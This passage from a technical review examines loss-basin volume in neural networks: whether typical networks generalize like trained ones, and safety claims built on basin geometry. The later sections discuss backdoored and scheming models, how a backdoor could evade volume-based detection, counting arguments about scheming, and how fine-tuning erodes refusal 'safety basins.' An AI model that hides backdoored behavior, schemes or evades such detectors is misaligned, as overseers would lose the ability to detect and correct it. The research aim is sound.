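If one pair has a million times as many networks as another, the walk visits both equally often only when its estimate of g is a million times larger for the first. Equal visits therefore indicate that the estimates have the correct ratios. Among networks that get every training label right, a random search would most likely find one with the test accuracy where g is largest.

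The algorithm does not require the networks to lie in a convex, star-shaped or even connected region, but in practice the walk still has to reach them. Pakman and colleagues kept the walk among networks with at most five training errors, so it could not cross a barrier that required more than five errors. Even with this restriction, the runs for 300 or 600 training examples took between 11 and 27 days.

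### When typical networks match trained ones

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used similar methods for networks with ordinary weights. They treated each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as energy, so the logarithm of volume corresponds to entropy. For their larger networks, they replaced single random changes with molecular dynamics, a simulation that moves all the weights at once.

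At each level of training loss, they compared the test performance that filled the most volume with the average from SGD.

| Task | Training examples | Trainable parameters | Largest-volume networks compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points on spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | More accurate |
| Predicting house prices | 730 | 6,661 | Lower test loss |
| Recognizing MNIST digits | 250 | 362 | Generally more accurate |
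| Predicting a property of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | Similar or slightly lower test loss |

These results support the total-volume version. As a check, an ordinary molecular simulation was run at low temperature on the MNIST task, and test accuracy slowly rose to the value that the volume estimates had predicted.

The advantage over standard training shrank as networks got wider. When the task was fitting a spiral function, it had disappeared at a width of 1,000, where the network had more than a million parameters. Yang and colleagues also had to keep the weights within a fixed range, ±2/√W for a network of width W, to make the volume finite. They report that reasonable changes to the range made no qualitative difference. But any such limit excludes networks with large weights, much as weight decay discourages them, and this may itself help generalization.

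### A gap that narrows with more data

Pakman and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains why Peleg and Hein's results differ from those of Yang and colleagues. They tested this on three networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights, using 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The table gives test accuracy for the smallest network on MNIST.

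| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap | SGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

For all three networks, on both datasets and with both training methods, the gap at 600 images was less than half the gap at 30. In four of the twelve comparisons, however, it grew between 300 and 600 images. The gap never closed, and the smallest at 600 images was 5.4 points.

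Part of the narrowing is unavoidable, because accuracies near 100% can differ by only a few percentage points. In the table, however, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. By this ratio, the advantage of gradient descent grew for all three networks on MNIST but shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

Dataset size alone also does not explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that typical networks beat SGD with 250 MNIST images, but Pakman and colleagues found that they trailed it by 6.5 to 14.9 points with 300. The networks differed much more, with 362 ordinary weights in Yang and colleagues' study and at least 75,958 binary weights in Pakman and colleagues'. The number of examples per weight may matter more than the total, which would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that the advantage fades in wide networks.

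Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that small binary networks differ from typical ones. Standard training is also harder to apply to binary weights, so their baselines may not represent how well gradient descent does in ordinary networks.

### Why volume could favor generalization

Pakman and colleagues describe a counting argument for why random networks should generalize if there is enough data. Let p be the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the correct function. Guess and check then needs at most about 1/p guesses on average. A function that is wrong on a share e of all inputs fits n random examples by luck with probability (1 − e)^n. Among 1/p guesses, such an accident is unlikely unless e is below roughly

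ln(1/p) / n

If p is 10^−100, for example, ln(1/p) is about 230, and 10,000 examples keep the error near or below 2%. The formula does not include the number of parameters.

This argument requires no assumption about shape, because p includes every setting of the weights that computes the function. A ray estimate that captures only part of that volume would make p too small. The resulting limit on the error would still hold but would be looser.

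The argument helps only if the correct function has a reasonably large p, which depends on how well the architecture suits the task. Pakman and colleagues therefore think a bias toward simple functions explains generalization better than volume does. They object that the training set alone does not determine which networks generalize, so the volume of "good" networks is undefined until we specify the data used to test them.

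In matrix factorization, a common test case for theory, the network multiplies several weight matrices together, and their product has to match a target. Proofs show that guess and check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider, and can be inferior to gradient descent, but that it generalizes better as the number of matrices grows.

One example is the task of filling in the missing entries of a table whose rows are all multiples of one another. In a product of two very wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many independent terms, and different entries are nearly independent, so the known entries give almost no information about the missing ones. In a product of many random matrices, each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound until the rows are nearly multiples of one another. Most of the parameter volume therefore produces tables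 with approximately the structure the task requires.

Depth may not help in this way on real tasks. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, adding layers made guess and check less accurate, while adding width made little difference. Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling did better in their wider network and that depth had mixed effects. No general rule yet describes how a network's size affects the share of its volume that generalizes.

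### Local entropy and the arrangement of labels

Features of a dataset other than the number of training examples also affect volume. Bae and Jeong used 512 training examples throughout and varied how thoroughly the two labels were mixed among similar examples. They measured dataset complexity as the share of an example's nearest neighbors that have a different label, averaged over neighborhoods of up to 22 examples and divided by the share expected if the labels were random. Complexity ranged from about 0.013, for distinguishing the digits 0 and 1, to 0.277, for distinguishing 4 and 9.

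Local entropy is the logarithm of the shell average described earlier, divided by the number of parameters. It reflects how much low-loss volume lies at each distance from a trained network. In the experiments, it fell more sharply close to the network for more complex datasets. Farther out, it declined at a similar rate for all the datasets with gradually varied label mixing.

In these networks, the fall in local entropy for each equal increase in squared distance first got larger and then smaller. An ellipsoid cannot reproduce this pattern, because if the loss were exactly quadratic, the fall could only stay the same or get smaller. This result does not depend on the region being star-shaped.

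Bae and Jeong report the sampled networks' accuracy only on training examples. In their MNIST experiments, the contraction was sharpest with random labels, which leave nothing to generalize, but this result compares different tasks. Testing the volume hypothesis requires comparing networks that fit the same training data but differ in how well they generalize.

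## Safety claims that rest on basin geometry

Some researchers use the size and shape of loss basins to draw conclusions about AI safety, such as whether a model hides unwanted behavior or how easily further training can undo its safeguards. These conclusions depend more on the geometry than comparisons of test accuracy do, because a dangerous behavior may leave the ordinary loss unchanged.

### Volume as a detector of hidden behavior

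A backdoor is a behavior a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A scheming model behaves well in training and testing so that it can pursue other goals later. Ordinary tests can miss both. Scherlis and Belrose hope estimates of local volume will eventually help detect them. A network with an extra hidden behavior should contain more information, so it should have a smaller local volume and be harder to find by choosing weights at random.

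Their evidence is the poisoned image classifier, whose estimated volume was smaller than a normal network's. The difference also appeared when they compared outputs only on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. This is encouraging because someone looking for a backdoor will not know the trigger. But poisoning makes a network less accurate on new images in general, whereas a backdoor may change its outputs on almost none of them.

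The toy network with a third weight, w, shows how a backdoor could escape detection. This weight multiplies a second input, which is zero in all ordinary examples. Suppose a clean network has w = 0 and a backdoored one has w = 5, with the same u and v, so that a nonzero second input triggers the backdoor. Because w has no effect on ordinary examples, both networks lie in the same behavioral neighborhood, the same part of it is visible from each, and their local volumes are equal. Volume can reveal a hidden behavior only if that behavior restricts weights that also matter for ordinary behavior.

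Ray estimates can also be too low by different amounts for different models, depending on the neighborhood's shape. A harmless model whose neighborhood is much wider in some directions than in others could look suspicious, while a backdoored model with a rounder neighborhood could look harmless.

EleutherAI later tested the idea on POSER, a benchmark for telling deliberately misaligned language models from aligned ones. The best method in the original POSER work adds random noise to a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. EleutherAI confirmed that large enough activation noise changes the outputs of misaligned models more than those of aligned ones. The researchers then added noise to the weights instead, as a volume estimate requires. Contrary to their expectations, the misaligned models changed slightly less on average than the aligned ones. Volume also separated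 the two groups poorly. Restricting the weight noise to the layer used for the activation noise did not resolve the disagreement between the two results.

EleutherAI also tried to detect anomalous inputs by computing a local volume for each input. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Treating small volumes as anomalous scored 0.380, worse than guessing. Comparing the distances along a fixed set of random directions scored 0.572, and the best method based on activations scored 0.762. EleutherAI had no plans to continue this research.

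These failures concern volume estimates, so a more accurate estimator might do better. A convincing test would use many pairs of models that differ only in whether they have a backdoor, and would keep the trigger out of the comparison data. It should also compare the estimator with rival methods, such as the scanner for open-weight models that Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) aims to make possible.

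*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow set of examples leaves biases that are easy to detect, and that mixing in unrelated data can greatly reduce them. A detector that works on narrowly trained test models might be responding to these biases, and could fail on a model that acquired its hidden behavior another way.

### Counting possible schemers

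Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses an argument that training may well produce schemers. A model that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now serves most of them. So there are "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

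Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument about overfitting. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,000,000 functions fit the examples. Only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 of these gets more than half of the other problems right. If training picked uniformly from this set, the resulting function would practically never generalize, but trained networks do generalize.

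Networks that fail to generalize do exist, and Belrose and Pope point to poisoned ones that lie close to the networks SGD finds. The mistake is to treat every function as equally likely. Even drawing weights at random favors some functions, since they take up far more volume in weight space than others. Peleg and Hein's guess-and-check networks accordingly did far better than chance on new images.

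*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later essay, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is undefined until we say how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose two random endpoints, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose a random midpoint inside the circle. In the same way, counting goals, functions or weight settings can give three different probabilities of scheming.

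For neural networks, the distribution of starting weights is a natural choice, and Scherlis and Belrose give a formula that shows what else we need. Let A be the set of low-loss networks that scheme and B the set of those that do not. Then

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] + log [f(A)/f(B)]

Here P is the probability that training ends in a set, μ₀ is the probability that random starting weights fall in it, and f is the average factor by which training raises the probability density inside it. The first term compares volumes, and the second measures how far training favors one set over another of the same volume. Scherlis and Belrose hypothesize that for suitable sets the volume term is larger, even at the end of training, but the second term can outweigh a difference in volume. If schemers filled 10^1000 times as much volume as non-schemers, but training raised the density 10^1200 times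 as much among non-schemers, training would almost never produce a schemer.

No existing estimator can measure even the total volume of parameter space that scheming models occupy. That volume would include every region containing schemers, but ray methods measure only the part of one region that can be reached in a straight line from one network. If we compare two volumes estimated this way, both omit the parts the rays can't reach, so we can't tell whether the ratio is too high or too low. Defining neighborhoods by similar outputs doesn't help if we compare outputs only on training data, because a successful schemer gives the same outputs there as a well-behaved model.

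The Wang–Landau algorithm can estimate the size of a whole set of networks without assuming the set's shape, but it has to classify each network it visits. Pakman and colleagues could do this by measuring test accuracy, but nobody has a comparably quick and reliable test for scheming.

Success against overfitting is only modest reassurance about scheming. Researchers can measure overfitting on held-out data and have spent decades choosing architectures and training methods that avoid it, but they have had no such feedback on scheming. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the counting argument, in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously. Belrose and Pope object that one could have said the same of overfitting.

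A commenter on the Bertrand essay proposes counting weight settings directly, and expects that only a vanishingly small share of the settings that would make an enormous network superintelligent would also make it friendly. The essay's author calls this a more reasonable starting point but compares it with biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. In the formula, selection can make the second term large enough to outweigh a tiny volume.

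One could test the argument by giving tiny networks a task that either a conditional or an unconditional rule can solve. Counting the networks that follow each rule would give the volume term, and repeated training runs would give the final odds. The difference between the two is the density term, which would show how well volume alone predicts the outcome.

### Refusals that survive random changes

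Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken the refusals. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied this by adding random changes to the weights of four open-weight chat models. The researchers scaled the changes to the size of each layer's weights and measured how often the models complied with 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing up to a certain distance from the original weights, beyond which refusals dropped abruptly. The paper calls the region where the models keep refusing a safety basin. Models in this region respond similarly to harmful requests, but the region need not match the one where loss is low.

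Peng and colleagues also proposed a score, VISAGE, which averages a model's safety margin as its weights are moved in random directions, by up to half their size. Before their weights were changed, all four models looked safe, complying with between 0.19% and 2.5% of a longer list of 520 harmful requests. LLaMA3 had a higher VISAGE score than LLaMA2, although LLaMA2 complied least often. They say that models with higher scores stay safer after fine-tuning, and that safety remains intact as long as fine-tuning keeps the weights inside the basin.

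The difficulty is knowing where the basin ends. If it were round, a few random directions would be enough to find the edge. *AsFT* (2025), which builds on this work, formally defines the safety basin by changes along two random directions, which leaves billions of other directions unspecified. Suppose a model has seven billion weights and its basin is an ellipsoid with a half-width of 0.01 in one direction and 10 in all the others. By the formula for random rays, a typical ray is almost exactly 10 long, a thousand times the distance to the nearest edge. Random rays therefore underestimate the basin's volume and overestimate its safety margin.

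Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain why random changes do so little damage. They measure harm by the KL divergence from the original model on examples of safe behavior. For a short random step of length η in n dimensions, the average harm is about

η² tr(F) / (2n)

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which is the Hessian of this KL divergence. If only d directions matter, a random step has about d/n of its squared length in them. With 1,000 equally sensitive directions among seven billion, a step that lies entirely in those directions does seven million times as much harm as a random step of the same length. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering a specific 3% of a model's weights caused safety to collapse, while altering a random 3% had a negligible effect.

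*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* compares three fine-tuning directions for Qwen2.5-7B, using steps of the same length as the random ones. The landscape toward an officially fine-tuned version of the model resembled the random case. The basin was narrower and steeper toward a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, and safety collapsed fastest toward a version trained on harmful requests. The paper's test that more than 90% of random directions are safe cannot establish what happens along any of these three, because they come from fine-tuning rather than random sampling.

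The paper also proves a bound that covers every direction. Suppose we add noise with standard deviation σ to each weight, and the model's average safety score is p. After any move of length d, the average score with the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper establishes that p is at least 0.9 when σ is 0.003. The guaranteed score then falls to 0.5 once d reaches about 0.0038. The noise itself has a length of about 250, so the model tolerates typical changes some 65,000 times as long as the longest change for which the bound guarantees even half the score. A single step of the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 10^−5 can move seven billion weights a total distance of about 0.8, already far outside the guarantee.

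The paper describes the guarantee as loose, and a larger basin would improve it. Adding noise to the weights while pretraining a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters made the model more resistant to noise, and it lost less of its earlier ability in later fine-tuning. The paper also suggests that random noise gives an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning. However, the model tolerated less movement in the Alpaca fine-tuning direction than in random directions, which is a reason not to rely on that limit for ordinary fine-tuning.

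### How fine-tuning bends toward sensitive directions

Fine-tuning can reach the sensitive directions even if its first step avoids them. A small example shows the mechanism that Springer and colleagues propose. Let x be a harmless direction and y a sensitive one, and let the fine-tuning loss near the starting point (0, 0) be

L(x, y) = −x + cxy

The initial downhill direction is purely along x. Once x is positive, the slope in the y direction is cx, so y starts to move as well. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about −ct²/2. If the harm is ½λy², it is about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by about 16.

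Springer and colleagues prove a general result for models that meet three conditions. A few high-curvature directions must account for nearly all the sensitivity, the first fine-tuning step must barely move along them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend the path toward them. Under these conditions, harm grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training, where t is training time. A defense that blocks the sensitive directions only at the start would fail later. The theorem does not show that real fine-tuning meets the third condition.

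Their experiments test only part of this account. In two small language models, the estimated Fisher matrices did have a few dominant directions. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and measured how strongly each change in the weights overlapped with those directions. When they updated all the weights, the overlap mostly separated datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm. It did not do so for one selected set of ordinary instructions or for low-rank adapters, which are small add-ons trained while the original weights stay fixed. They did not measure the bending because it required too much computation, so the t⁴ law remains untested.

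The geometry also depends on which requests we use to measure safety. Peng and colleagues found that prompts designed to get past a model's refusals often stop working after a slight random change to its weights. For those prompts, the original model is an unsafe point with safer models around it. A useful test of safety basins would therefore use several kinds of requests and measure the distance to failure along the paths of many real fine-tuning runs.

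### Narrow and general misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one subject can make it give harmful answers on many others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* that training produces this broad change, even though the data require only a narrow one, because the general solution is more efficient and more stable.

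A chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. When the training included a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model on questions about other subjects, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects removed the general misalignment only when the bad advice was so diluted that the model gave it less than 5% of the time.

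They trained three pairs of narrow and general solutions, all confined to one of the model's 48 layers. One pair used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The other two used low-rank adapters, of rank 1 and rank 32. In each pair, the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data, usually with smaller parameters. To measure stability, they replaced the trained parameters x with

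x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x. At any given ε, the loss on the medical data rose more for the narrow solution. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solutions turned into general ones.

The noise test assumes that ε is a fair unit for comparing the two solutions. If y has the same length as x, a small ε moves the parameters by about ε times their length. Narrow solutions usually work best with larger parameters, so the same ε moves them farther. If a narrow solution were twice as long and the curvature were equal, its loss would rise four times as much. The result could reflect size more than sharpness. Scaling noise to size still makes sense for adapters. An adapter multiplies two matrices, and doubling one while halving the other leaves the product unchanged, so noise of a fixed absolute size would produce different results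 for equivalent adapters. At rank 32, however, other changes to the matrices that preserve their product can still affect the result.

The choice of loss also favors the general solution, because the test measures only the medical loss, while the narrow solution minimizes the medical loss plus the penalty. Removing the penalty made the parameters move away from the narrow solution, so it was not at a minimum of the medical loss. This is good evidence that ordinary training tends toward the general solution, but it does not compare the widths of two minima. It also suggests that no high barrier in the medical loss separates the two solutions, since ordinary training got from one to the other. When a reader of the results asked about a low-loss path, the researchers replied only that plots might follow.

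That discussion also offers an explanation that does not depend on flatness. A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to classify each question as medical or not, and any uncertainty lowers the probability it assigns to the bad answer. A model that always gives bad advice does not need to classify the question, so it can reach a lower loss even if every training question is medical.

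Random noise within an adapter also covers only a tiny part of parameter space. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* reports that misalignment peaked at adapter ranks of around 50, which suggests that rank can affect which solution training reaches. But only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that there is one general solution. They rewrote training examples from advice into computer code, or the reverse, while keeping their content, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones. For an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those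 from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found misalignment highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Neither study repeats the noise test, so the stability result still holds for the medical data but may not hold for other datasets. To test this, researchers could use noise of equal absolute length as well as equal relative length, apply the noise to the full model, and include training data in different formats.

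### Learning coefficients and AI alignment

AI alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people want, and is unrelated to aligning the weights of two networks. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that training data can specify the intended behavior perfectly and still produce different behavior. A simple misaligned solution may fit the data slightly worse but have a smaller learning coefficient, in which case Bayesian learning favors it until there is enough data. In the earlier example, where the coefficients differed by 100 and the losses by 0.001, the switch to the better-fitting solution came at about 1.4 million training examples.

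This argument conflicts with the hope of detecting schemers by volume. Scherlis and Belrose expect hidden behavior to make a network more complex and its region smaller. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about misaligned solutions that are simpler than the aligned one and so have broader regions. A detector that flags small volumes would rate such a solution as safer than the aligned one. Both kinds of misalignment could exist, so small volume is not a reliable sign of either safety or danger.

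The comparison ignores the constant in the volume law, though it does not assume an ellipsoid or a star-shaped region. In the same case, with 100,000 training examples, the difference in coefficients favors the simpler solution by a factor of 10^500. This advantage would be canceled if the aligned solution's constant were 10^500 times larger, which would require increasing each of a billion widths by just over one part in a million.

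Errors in the estimated coefficients can also shift the predicted switch. If the true difference between the two solutions' coefficients were 100 but an estimator gave 10, the predicted switch would come at about 117,000 examples instead of 1.4 million, and developers would expect the aligned solution far too early. The restraint in the usual estimator can make coefficients much too small, though it could make the difference between two solutions either too small or too large.

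Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the argument as a proof of concept and acknowledge that SGD need not find the solutions that Bayesian learning prefers. As evidence that SGD and Bayesian learning can behave similarly, they cite work by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. Training first approached a solution that generalizes, then moved to one that memorizes and has a higher estimated coefficient. The simpler solution, with the lower coefficient, was the desirable one in that case, but the safety argument depends on the misaligned solution being simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support this by reasoning that human values are more complicated than shortcuts, but they do not measure the coefficients of an aligned and a misaligned model.

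They consider the objection that trial and error may be enough to align future systems. They reply that engineers built early steam engines by tinkering but needed thermodynamics to run engines safely at higher pressures. They concede that the understanding they call for may be out of reach.

Researchers could test the argument directly on a small model with a known shortcut and a known intended solution, if they can calculate the coefficients and constants for both. They could then vary the amount of training data and check whether SGD switches from the shortcut to the intended solution near the predicted point.
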